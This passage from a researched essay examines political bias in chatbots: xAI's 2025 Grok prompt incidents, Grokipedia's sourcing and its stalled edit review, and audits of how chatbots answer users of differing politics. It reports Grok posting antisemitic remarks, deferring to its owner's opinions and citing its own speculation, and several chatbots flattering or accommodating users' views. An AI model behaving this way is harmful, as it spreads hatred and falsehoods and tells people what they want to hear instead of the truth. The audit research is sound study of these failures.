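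Small adjustments can therefore matter more in a chatbot than in a feed. If new weights cut one side's share of a 20-post feed from 11 posts to 9, readers still see both sides and may not notice. If a chatbot always stated the view that was slightly ahead, the same change would reverse its answer for every user. Real chatbots change less abruptly because they choose their words partly at random and often describe several views.

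The company behind a chatbot can change its training, its system prompt, or its retrieval, the step that looks up web pages and posts after a question arrives. The system prompt is the quickest of the three to edit and is in plain English, but its effects can be hard to predict, as xAI found several times in 2025.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

Musk launched Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists Grok's main failures in the first half of 2025. In February, users who read Grok's displayed reasoning found an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that an employee had added the instruction thinking it would help, that Musk had not been involved, and that xAI had withdrawn it.

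On 14 May Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to publish its prompts from then on. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the first published version contained instructions to be extremely sceptical, not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and to hold to "truth-seeking and neutrality".

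Musk also objected to particular answers that summer. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he promised to fix the answer by morning. It changed to low fertility rates, one of his concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims that day and took the bot offline.

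In its apology, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI instead blamed a code update on the night of 7 July, which had brought back old instructions that stayed active for 16 hours. xAI tested these line by line and identified three that had caused the trouble. One described Grok as not afraid to offend politically correct people. The others directed it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led Grok to echo whatever hatred was already in a thread, which fits Musk's comment that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". The engagement standard had also replaced the truth standard, since Grok fitted its replies to the conversation it had joined.

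### What a prompt alone can do

These incidents were crude failures, but a *New York Times* test published in September 2025 measured gradual changes. The reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, using system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Because the reporters varied the prompts, the differences in Grok's answers mostly reflect the prompts rather than the model's training.

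By 11 July the answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. They had moved left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

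The prompts moved Grok to the right overall, but not reliably. Musk complained in a 12 July post, reproduced by Maginative, that he had spent hours on the system prompt without success because of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was already planning to change the training, having written in June that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the whole corpus of human knowledge, correct its errors and retrain on the result.

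Outsiders can detect an unannounced change to a chatbot's prompt. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a test that needs only the chatbot's answers. An auditor asks the same questions many times on two dates and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor then averages the lists for each date and measures how similar the two averages are. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, a program repeatedly shuffles the answers between the dates and compares the averages again. If the shuffled batches are almost always more alike than the real ones, the test flags a change. In 50 trials with Grok 4, it flagged all 37 cases in which the prompt differed and none of the 13 in which it was the same.

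The test shows that answers have changed, but not in which direction or why. It also assumes that the underlying model has stayed the same, so it could not separate the effects of a new prompt from those of the retraining Musk had in mind. Outsiders also cannot easily establish intent. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's answers on abortion had changed again between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, but could not determine whether xAI intended the change.

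### Looking up the owner's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after the Hitler posts, and Musk called it "maximally truth-seeking". Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a contested question. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this at the first attempt by asking whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict and requesting a one-word answer. Grok's displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject. It answered "Israel". For another user, it searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it wrote a long comparison of arguments on both sides.

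Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) called Grok's searches for Musk's views deliberate deception. Willison thought they were probably unintended, because the system prompt, which Grok readily repeated, never mentioned Musk. Grok may have inferred that Musk's opinion was relevant because he owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to align with them.

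The evidence favours Willison's account, since anyone trying to hide the practice would be unlikely to display the searches. But the lack of an instruction in the prompt doesn't rule out a cause in the training. xAI wrote in a prompt comment that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). If nobody intended the behaviour, an owner can influence a chatbot without giving any instruction, much as newspaper staff may guess what the proprietor wants to read.

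xAI's immediate remedy was a new line in the prompt saying that responses must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The published prompts made it possible to check this. But they were not a complete record, because Willison could not find the line about offending politically correct people, which xAI had blamed for the Hitler posts, anywhere in their published history. xAI was updating that record by hand.

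### What "truth-seeking" meant in practice

Some of xAI's instructions suited a truth-seeking design. Grok could make politically incorrect claims only if they were well substantiated, and xAI wrote that following Musk's opinions was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". Refusing to defer to authority can also be sensible. The World Health Organization, for example, was wrong about airborne transmission of COVID-19.

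In other instructions, xAI told Grok in advance which sources to trust less. Grok had to assume that media viewpoints were biased, but the lines Willison quoted included no such warning about posts on X. After the searches for Musk's views came to light, xAI also told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences. xAI wanted to stop it from finding the "MechaHitler" meme and adopting the name. But taken literally, the instruction would also have kept Grok from using accurate news reports about its behaviour.

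Grok's answers about political violence show how the choice of evidence can affect an answer. In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be more deadly, a claim that several studies supported. Under the prompt of 6 July, Grok told the *Times* that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. The new prompt apparently changed which measure users heard about, but the two statements do not directly contradict each other, because one is about deaths and the other about incidents. A truth-seeking answer would have given both counts and explained what each included.

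Musk's method of collecting training material was further from the standard. On 21 June 2025 he asked X's users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Czopek found many such falsehoods, though xAI may have filtered them out before training.

A month later, on 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that used the same vocabulary. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* told federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It defined truth-seeking as answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This is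 a fair description of a truth-seeking design, but the order left agencies and developers to decide which information counts as reliable.

The neutrality principle barred models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and it gave no conservative example. Developers could not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asked for them or could readily see them. Companies could meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, so an instruction to distrust the media might pass, but only if the company published it. The order applied only to what the government bought, so it did not directly regulate Grok's answers on X.

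### Wikipedia's consensus and Grokipedia's single author

Under Wikipedia's policies, by contrast, volunteer editors are supposed to report what reliable published sources support, rather than decide what is true from their own knowledge, and to give each significant view space in proportion to its presence in those sources. An edit stands unless someone objects. If someone reverses it, the editors argue on a public discussion page and may invite others to comment. In a formal discussion, an uninvolved editor judges which side has the better arguments under the site's policies, rather than simply counting votes.

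This is consensus-seeking, but unlike Community Notes it does not require approval from opposed camps. The editors who take part must agree on what the sources say, so the result depends heavily on who they are and which sources they accept. They maintain a list of 880 frequently discussed sources, with categories such as "generally reliable" and "generally unreliable". Critics say that the editors and their sources lean left, and David Rozado found in a 2024 analysis that Wikipedia's articles associated right-leaning public figures with somewhat more negative sentiment. But Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu found that articles with more revisions showed less bias, which is consistent with editors correcting each other.

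Musk had called Wikipedia "Wokepedia". On 27 October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, which Musk said would aim at "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". Readers could suggest edits, which Grok accepted or rejected.

Much of Grokipedia's first version came from Wikipedia. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of its 885,279 articles and found that 56% carried a notice of adaptation from Wikipedia. One article without the notice even had the same grammatical mistake as the Wikipedia version. In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) classed only 34% of 17,790 article pairs as highly similar. Their sample was drawn from Wikipedia's most-edited pages, and Grok seems to have rewritten articles on prominent and disputed subjects most heavily. Triedman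 and Mantzarlis found that 93% of the articles they examined from Wikipedia's list of controversial topics lacked the notice.

The rewritten articles had weaker sources. Sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable made up 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 12.7% of Wikipedia's. Articles citing at least one blacklisted source were nine times as common on Grokipedia. Part of that gap arose because its articles were longer and cited about twice as many sources, so each had more chances to include a bad one. As a share of all citations, blacklisted sources were a little under four times as common. It is hardly surprising that Wikipedia follows its own list better, but independent ratings of news sites gave a similar result. (Triedman works part-time for a commercial arm of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, a connection the paper discloses.)

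Grokipedia also cited Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to X users' conversations with the chatbot. A claim at the start of the article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt came from a conversation in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok described its findings as "some solid, some speculative". When one model writes an encyclopedia, the articles can thus cite the model's guesses as sources without another author there to object.

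Mohammadi and Yasseri measured the political leaning of the news sites that each article cited. Among the rewritten articles, Grokipedia's sources were on average further right than Wikipedia's, especially on religion and history, but in many articles the sources shifted left. The most-cited news sites in the rewritten articles still leaned mostly left. The study's method covers only news media and rates a site by its audience rather than by what it publishes.

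*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four language models to rate articles about 1,394 members of governments around the world, on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to 2 (strongly biased in favour). The models judged 39% of Grokipedia's articles to be biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia treated economically right-wing politicians more favourably and supporters of gay and transgender equality less favourably, while Wikipedia favoured those supporters.

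All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral, although the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. The result is therefore hard to attribute to bias in rival companies' models. But all four may share a bias, because language models usually learn from Wikipedia, among other texts, and could have come to treat its tone as neutral. Vlahos and colleagues also took their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's policy, though most ratings stayed the same when they removed the definition.

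### Politicians' biographies

Koch and Posztos (2026) asked in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* whether Grokipedia favours one party, the politicians Musk supports, or something else. They compared biographies of 1,162 Democratic and Republican politicians in February 2026, and of 1,614 in November, five days after the midterm elections. Most of the politicians were historical figures or had left office.

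Koch and Posztos used a language model trained on political text to estimate, for each sentence, the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. They define an article's lean as its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. One of their examples is a sentence about Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signing an abortion law. Wikipedia's version only reports the signing, while Grokipedia's begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The estimated probability that the author supports conservatives is almost 0 for Wikipedia's version and almost 1 for Grokipedia's.

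In the February sample, Grokipedia's biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans but only 53% of Democrats. On average, biographies of Republicans were 0.126 further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, while those of Democrats barely differed.

This looks like party favouritism, but Koch and Posztos found another pattern among the 1,022 politicians who had voted in Congress. Political scientists use voting records to place members of Congress on a scale that runs roughly from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). On both encyclopedias, the more conservative a politician's votes, the more conservative the author of the biography seemed. The increase was 2.08 times as steep on Grokipedia. The difference between the two encyclopedias follows the line

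$$\text{shift} = 0.067 + 0.227\,x$$

where $x$ is the politician's voting score and a positive shift means that Grokipedia leans further right. A conservative at 0.5 moves right by 0.18. A liberal at −0.6 moves left by 0.07. The line crosses zero at about −0.3, so Democrats on either side of that point move in opposite directions, which explains why only about half of them move right. The steeper slope also appears within each party.

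Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. They are right about the slope, but their conclusion leaves out the constant of 0.067, which adds a rightward shift for every politician. Of two politicians equally far from zero, at 0.4 and −0.4, the conservative moves right by 0.16 and the liberal moves left by only 0.02. Whether the constant amounts to a right-wing slant depends on whether zero is a fair centre, which cannot be determined from a scale built from votes in Congress.

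They suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. This explanation fits the biographies of Republicans, which gained conservative-sounding text and almost no liberal-sounding text, better than those of Democrats, which gained nearly equal amounts of both. Grokipedia may give more room to conservative criticism of Democrats than to liberal criticism of Republicans. Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed prominent accounts of controversies in the entries on two left-wing politicians, Pramila Jayapal and Keir Starmer, but two entries are weak evidence.

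To test for Musk's influence, Koch and Posztos looked at races in which his political action committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000. The biographies of the 27 Republicans in these races moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference of 0.016 (95% confidence interval −0.039 to 0.072) could easily be due to chance. This is decent evidence that nobody gave a large extra boost to the candidates Musk paid to support. The comparison is of little use for judging whether his general views affected the encyclopedia, because a general preference for conservatives would move both groups right equally.

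### Describing a view or endorsing it

The main weakness of the biography study is that the classifier may mistake a description of someone's views for support of them. An accurate biography of a strong conservative has to mention conservative positions. Wikipedia's lean also rises with the subject's ideology, which Koch and Posztos take as a sign that the classifier reacts to such descriptions. They cite the DeWine sentence as evidence that Grokipedia's framing also plays a part. But DeWine has long opposed abortion, and the sentence sounds partisan mostly because of the term "pro-life", which is widely used as a plain label.

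Grokipedia could therefore have a steeper slope simply because it describes positions more often. Its greater length does not seem to be the reason, because the slope was still about twice as steep in the third of pairs with the most similar lengths. Phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress were also more common in Republicans' biographies, but an article can likewise use these phrases just to report what a politician said. To tell whether an article takes sides or only reports positions, people would have to read its sentences and mark the ones that take sides.

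Grokipedia's differences from Wikipedia are not necessarily errors. If Wikipedia's biographies made conservatives sound more moderate than they are, some of Grokipedia's shift would be a correction. The large comparisons measure similarity, sources and tone. None of them tests whether the articles' claims are true, which can't be inferred from an article's political slant or tone.

The checks of individual claims are less systematic. PolitiFact found errors and poor sourcing where Grokipedia departed from Wikipedia (Tuquero, 2025). DiresTa reports in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Grokipedia's original entry on her falsely accused her research team of censoring 22 million tweets. These cases show that Grokipedia published serious mistakes, but not how its error rate compares with Wikipedia's.

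### An encyclopedia that stopped taking corrections

In its first few months, Grokipedia corrected some mistakes faster than a committee could. Readers who suggested an edit typically got a decision in about three minutes, and before late April 2026 Grok accepted 76.5% of suggested factual corrections.

Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested edits in April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages and found no decisions in the three months before their August article, with 13,002 suggestions still waiting. The halt affected pages about football clubs as well as politicians, so it was probably not an attempt to protect particular political claims. To check whether Grok was still making edits that weren't visible, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and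 after 24 April and found no changes to the article text.

The public record of earlier edits was unreliable too. After xAI apparently rewrote much of the encyclopedia on 14 March, many accepted suggestions were relabelled as rejected in the log because the passages they referred to could no longer be found. Several of those changes were still in the articles. On Wikipedia, by contrast, anyone can see who changed a sentence and read the argument about it, which helps a reader start checking a doubtful claim but doesn't guarantee that the claim is true.

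Grokipedia has far fewer readers than Wikipedia, but its text also reaches users of other chatbots. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia and roughly 25 million of Wikipedia in AI systems' answers. The Grokipedia citations appeared most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Someone with a false statement in their Grokipedia biography could find it repeated elsewhere while their correction request sat unprocessed in a queue.

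## Do chatbots tell different users different things?

Everyone who opens a Grokipedia article reads the same text until xAI changes it. A chatbot writes each answer for one person, often after several messages that reveal that person's politics, and usually nobody else sees it. Some people expect chatbots to give nearly everyone the same answer, close to what experts think. Others expect accommodation, in which a chatbot shifts its answer towards the views the user seems to hold, so people with different views get different answers.

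### The case for convergence

Dan Williams, a British philosopher, made the first prediction in an essay of March 2026. He argued that social media took influence away from experts, while language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). His main reason is commercial. Social networks earn money from attention, whatever attracts it. AI companies are competing to sell expert-level intelligence, and a chatbot that gives partisan or false answers is a worse product and may bring lawsuits. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) adds that a law firm will not pay for entertaining but wrong summaries of case law, and that it is hard to make a model that is careful in professional work but careless about politics.

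Williams also thinks chatbots are good at getting people to accept what experts say. They can answer unusual questions at length without tiring, and people don't feel looked down on when a chatbot corrects them, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya.

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes media that bring people's views of reality closer together from media that drive them apart. The printing press drove them apart, partly because readers could compare texts that contradicted each other. American television brought them closer together. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three similar network newscasts. Matthews groups chatbots with television because developers train different chatbots on similar text and because a chatbot that knows nothing about its users treats them all the same way.

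Matthews uses the example of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent killed in Minneapolis in January 2026. Musk wrote that she had tried to run people over. When X users asked Grok about the video, it answered that she had not, and Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

Williams and Matthews describe something closer to seeking consensus among experts than to seeking truth. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired a reporter for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. Williams accepts that experts are sometimes wrong and that a narrower range of views could be dangerous. Hvylya reports that he calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own use of chatbots.

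### The case for accommodation

The opposite prediction is that chatbots will tell different users different things. Training makes chatbots favour the kinds of answers that raters graded highly. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so chatbots learn to agree with users as well as to be accurate.

A simple formula shows where this should matter most. Suppose raters score an answer by

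$$R = A + wG$$

where $A$ is its accuracy and $G$ its agreement with the user, both from 0 to 1, and $w$ is the weight that raters give to agreement. A climate sceptic asks whether people are warming the planet. An accurate answer scores 1, while a flattering one with an accuracy of 0.2 scores 0.2 + $w$, so flattery wins only if $w$ is above 0.8. Now someone asks whether abortion should be legal. If neither "yes" nor "no" is more accurate, even a tiny $w$ favours the answer the user wants.

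Law firms' demand for accuracy does not prevent this second kind of accommodation. The two arguments therefore conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about facts and the other applies most strongly to questions of value.

There is good evidence that chatbots tend to be agreeable. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when users described deception or illegal behaviour. But a chatbot that approves of how a user treated a friend won't necessarily adopt that user's politics.

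The commercial argument also depends on who pays. A commentary in the Miami Herald argues that advertising gives companies a reason to flatter users, because flattered users stay longer. Vox suggests that an AI company struggling to win business customers might take this approach. Matthews says sycophancy is his biggest doubt, though he expects serious cases only among a minority of users who have given a chatbot a lot of context.

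### Movement away from the extremes

*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, by John Burn-Murdoch (*Financial Times*, 28 March 2026), is one of three audits that bear on these predictions. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and had chatbots discuss each one several times with simulated users. According to Hvylya, half of these users had no political background and half had a persona based on real Americans' beliefs.

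All the chatbots moved users away from the most extreme positions. Grok moved them towards the centre-right, which meant a shift to the right for most people but towards the centre for hardline conservatives. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Burn-Murdoch reports that hardliners on both sides still moved towards the centre, on average, when the chatbots knew their politics.

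No real person changed their mind in this test, so Burn-Murdoch had to assume how far a conversation moves someone. James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing for UnHerd (2026), says that he averaged the user's first position $x$ with the chatbot's position $c$:

$$x' = 0.8x + 0.2c$$

If that is right, hardliners were almost certain to become more moderate. A user at the end of the scale can't become more extreme, and stays there only if the chatbot agrees completely. On a scale from 0 to 10, a user who starts at 0 and hears an answer of 2 moves to 0.4, while a user who starts at 10 and hears an answer of 8 moves to 9.6. Both become more moderate, although the chatbot gave them nearly opposite answers.

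Rosen-Birch also objects to the figure of 20%, which Burn-Murdoch supported with a study of chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people. Persuasion is not usually the aim of ordinary chatbots. Rosen-Birch's complaint that the article ignores sycophancy is less fair, because Burn-Murdoch did test chatbots that had information about their users' politics. However, the formula would make strong accommodation of those politics look like moderation.

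Another of Burn-Murdoch's findings doesn't depend on the formula. People who post on social media are more likely than the general population to believe that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism. The chatbots almost never agreed with such claims.

### Agreement in most conversations

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same month. The researchers used a DeepSeek model to simulate users with five personas, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. Each persona argued about immigration, elections and vaccines in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone, without naming its ideology. The researchers ran every combination of persona and tone 100 times, with ChatGPT and then with Grok.

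The chatbots converged towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, according to *AI Pandering*. This figure probably overstates how much they accommodated users, because each persona decided what counted as agreement and could keep trying. It was told to convince the chatbot and to end the conversation with one codeword once it had succeeded, or another if it concluded that it never would. A persona that never gave up and had a 15% chance of reading each reply as agreement would declare success within ten rounds in about 80% of conversations (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

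Some of the personas' positions were also easy to accept. The populist believed that questioning elections is a legitimate democratic act, and the mainstream liberal believed that American elections are overwhelmingly secure. A chatbot that gave every user the same accurate answers could agree with both.

The questions at the end of each conversation give better evidence, because Bisbee and colleagues worded them identically for everyone. When they asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, ChatGPT gave the populist right-wing persona an explicit "no" in roughly 60–70% of its answers, compared with over 85% for centrists and liberals. The remaining answers to conservatives typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. So conservatives were usually told the same fact, but less firmly. On the main cause of global warming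 and on whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT's answers did not vary with the persona's politics, and Grok's varied only slightly.

The chatbots also recommended different sources to different users. Grok recommended books by the economist Thomas Piketty only to the progressive persona and those by the conservative commentator Ann Coulter almost only to conservatives, while ChatGPT's recommendations were more mixed. ChatGPT suggested health-food restaurants to the progressive more often than to anyone else. Chatbots can tailor recommendations this way without saying anything false, but someone who follows such reading lists may end up with the kind of one-sided information that people usually blame on recommender systems.

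Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound, because the personas they used revealed their politics more clearly than most real users would. Another limitation is that the ChatGPT results come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

### Whether a chatbot answers, and what it answers

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Joan Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, measured separately whether a chatbot takes a side and which side it takes. The study covers 7,500 conversations between six systems and simulated users, who followed fixed scripts that were identical except for the views they expressed. In the abortion script, for example, the user spends seven messages chatting and revealing a view, asks "So should abortion be legal?" and then presses twice for a direct answer.

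Engagement is the share of answers in which the system gives a view of its own. "I think both sides have real merit" counts as a view, while a list of arguments from both sides counts as a refusal. Stance is the position of the answers that do take one, on a scale that for abortion runs from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Two language models scored every answer. Accommodation is then the slope $b$ in

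$$s = a + b\,u + c\,k$$

where $s$ is the stance, $u$ is the user's identity from −2 (strongly conservative) to 2 (strongly liberal), and $k$ is the number of times the user has pressed for an answer. GPT's slope on abortion was 0.79, so its answers to the two most opposed groups should differ by about 3.2 points. The table gives the actual averages:

| System | Refused to take a side on abortion | Average stance, lowest to highest user group |
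|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers for most groups |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | No answers |

GPT told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. Grok usually refused to take a side, but when it did, it agreed with conservatives and gave liberals an answer near or below the middle of the scale. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and in only about 3% of those to everyone else. Some of these positions were liberal and some conservative, so Claude treated users unequally without clearly agreeing with them. The estimated relationship between users' politics and Claude's positions is based on only 65 answers and did not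 hold in a check for differences in which users got an answer.

A chatbot can also stop being neutral before it refuses a question. DeepSeek declined most direct questions about abortion, but only after replying to the user's earlier remarks. Its replies to the last of those remarks scored an average of 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals.

These patterns depend on the topic. On Catalan independence, Claude refused nearly everyone equally, while DeepSeek answered most users and agreed with them. Timoneda also had the users discuss whether pineapple belongs on pizza, a question on which agreeing poses no risk to a company. All six systems shifted toward the user's view, Grok the most. This suggests that their restraint on abortion comes from choices in training or product design, since the systems can evidently detect a preference and follow it.

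On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong sceptics and strong believers almost the same answer, close to the scientific consensus and within 0.2 points of each other out of 10. Gemma avoided taking a position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Grok scored 9.64 when it had no information about the user but 6.78 with strong sceptics. It usually told sceptics that people cause warming but played down how serious it is, though about a quarter of its answers took the sceptics' side outright. Pressing Grok for a direct answer moved its score 0.85 points back towards the consensus each time. All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it.

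Grok was also the only system whose answers on gun control shifted toward the views a user had expressed on abortion. A user who had expressed conservative views on abortion could therefore get a more conservative answer on guns without having mentioned guns.

Timoneda had run the abortion script with Grok 3 in February 2026, so that version's results can be compared with those of Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 accommodated both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives after the user pressed a second time. At the same point, Grok 4.3 averaged 3.9 for strong liberals and 0.83 for strong conservatives. It still accommodated conservatives but no longer accommodated liberals. This change barely shows in the overall averages, which were 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3 with refusals counted as 5.

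Timoneda accessed GPT, Claude and Grok through developer interfaces, so these conversations probably lacked the system prompts that consumer apps add. This is a particular reason for caution about the Grok results, because the *New York Times* found in 2025 that Grok's answers were more neutral without the prompts used on X.

### Why the audits disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Burn-Murdoch tested whether a chatbot's answer was more moderate than its user, while the other two audits tested whether users with different views got different answers. Both can be true of the same chatbot. GPT's average answer on abortion was less extreme than the views of strong conservatives and strong liberals, so Burn-Murdoch's calculation would have shown it pulling both groups towards the middle, even though the two groups got answers more than three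 points apart.

Refusals can hide even larger differences. Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer 80% of the time, and its other answers score 0 for conservatives and 8 for liberals. If an auditor scores each refusal as 5, the averages are 4.0 and 5.6, which both look moderate. The same thing happens with Grok's answers on abortion. When refusals are scored as 5, its average stays near the middle for every group, which is consistent with Burn-Murdoch's description of Grok as moderate. When refusals are excluded, its answers to strong conservatives are close to supporting a total ban.

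The results also depend on how the simulated users behave. Bisbee and colleagues' personas tried to win an argument, whereas Timoneda's asked for an answer without saying which one they wanted. A user who argues gives a chatbot more reasons to concede, some of which may be good. People who use a chatbot to look something up probably resemble neither group, and may reveal nothing about their politics.

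Chatbots may accommodate users more in longer conversations. Timoneda cites work by Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues in which argument over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. But most of the adjustment may happen early. In Bisbee and colleagues' data, the similarity between the user's messages and the chatbot's replies was typically between 0.7 and 0.8 and rose by only 0.0016 per round, so ten more rounds would add less than 0.02.

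Grok accommodated climate sceptics much more in Timoneda's audit than in Bisbee and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Timoneda's users had spent seven messages on climate change, while Bisbee and colleagues' personas had discussed other subjects before the question came up. The audits also used different versions of Grok and different wording.

The convergence that Burn-Murdoch found on conspiracy theories holds under all of these explanations. Most systems in the other audits also stayed close to the evidence on vaccines and the climate. Williams's prediction is most accurate on questions that experts can settle, though Grok's answers to climate sceptics and ChatGPT's softer denials about illegal voting are exceptions. It is least accurate on abortion, where experts have no settled answer for chatbots to converge on.

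### How developers test for political bias

Timoneda describes tests that OpenAI and Anthropic publish of their own models. OpenAI's test, from October 2025, grades answers for bias, using about 500 prompts with five versions of the wording that differ in political slant. Anthropic's test, from November 2025, uses pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions. For example, a tester might ask for one argument for stricter gun laws and one against, then check whether the model put equal effort into both. Anthropic scores its own models and its competitors' on this even-handedness and on how often they refuse.

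A model that writes a strong essay for one side and a weak one for the other will do badly on Anthropic's test, and OpenAI's can reveal whether a model answers a loaded question in equally loaded terms. But each prompt in these tests starts a new conversation, so its wording is the model's only evidence of the user's politics.

A single-turn test would therefore miss DeepSeek's drift while users were still describing their views, and Grok's answers on guns. It could also miss Claude's tendency to answer strong conservatives more often, which appeared only after users had revealed their politics. A model with a low overall refusal rate may still refuse some groups more than others. Neither company's published guidance specifies how a model should treat someone whose politics it has inferred.

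Timoneda proposes that developers report, for each topic, the share of users a system answers, how that share and the system's stance vary with the user's identity, and what a refusal still conveys. Developers would repeat the test with every release, using public scripts that cost little to run. But a company could train its models to do well on those scripts, so auditors would also need some that the company had not seen.

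Chatbots' longer memories make such tests harder. ChatGPT can remember details from earlier conversations and follow custom instructions saved by the user. With memory switched on, a question that looks like a first message may come after months of political conversation. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) designed an audit around memory and custom instructions.

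Companies also have to decide which differences are acceptable. A chatbot can explain climate policy to a conservative in terms of energy costs and to a liberal in terms of public health without changing any facts. A truth-seeking design could allow this, but not telling one of them that warming is mostly natural. On abortion, a system that gives everybody the same verdict avoids accommodating users' views but also makes the company take a side, which may be why most of the six refused so often.

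### Asking Grok in public

When someone replies to a post on X with "@grok is this true?", Grok usually answers within seconds, and anyone reading the thread can see the answer. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and its competitor Perplexity to check posts on X between February and September 2025. Some of these requests were insincere, made to mock whoever wrote the post.

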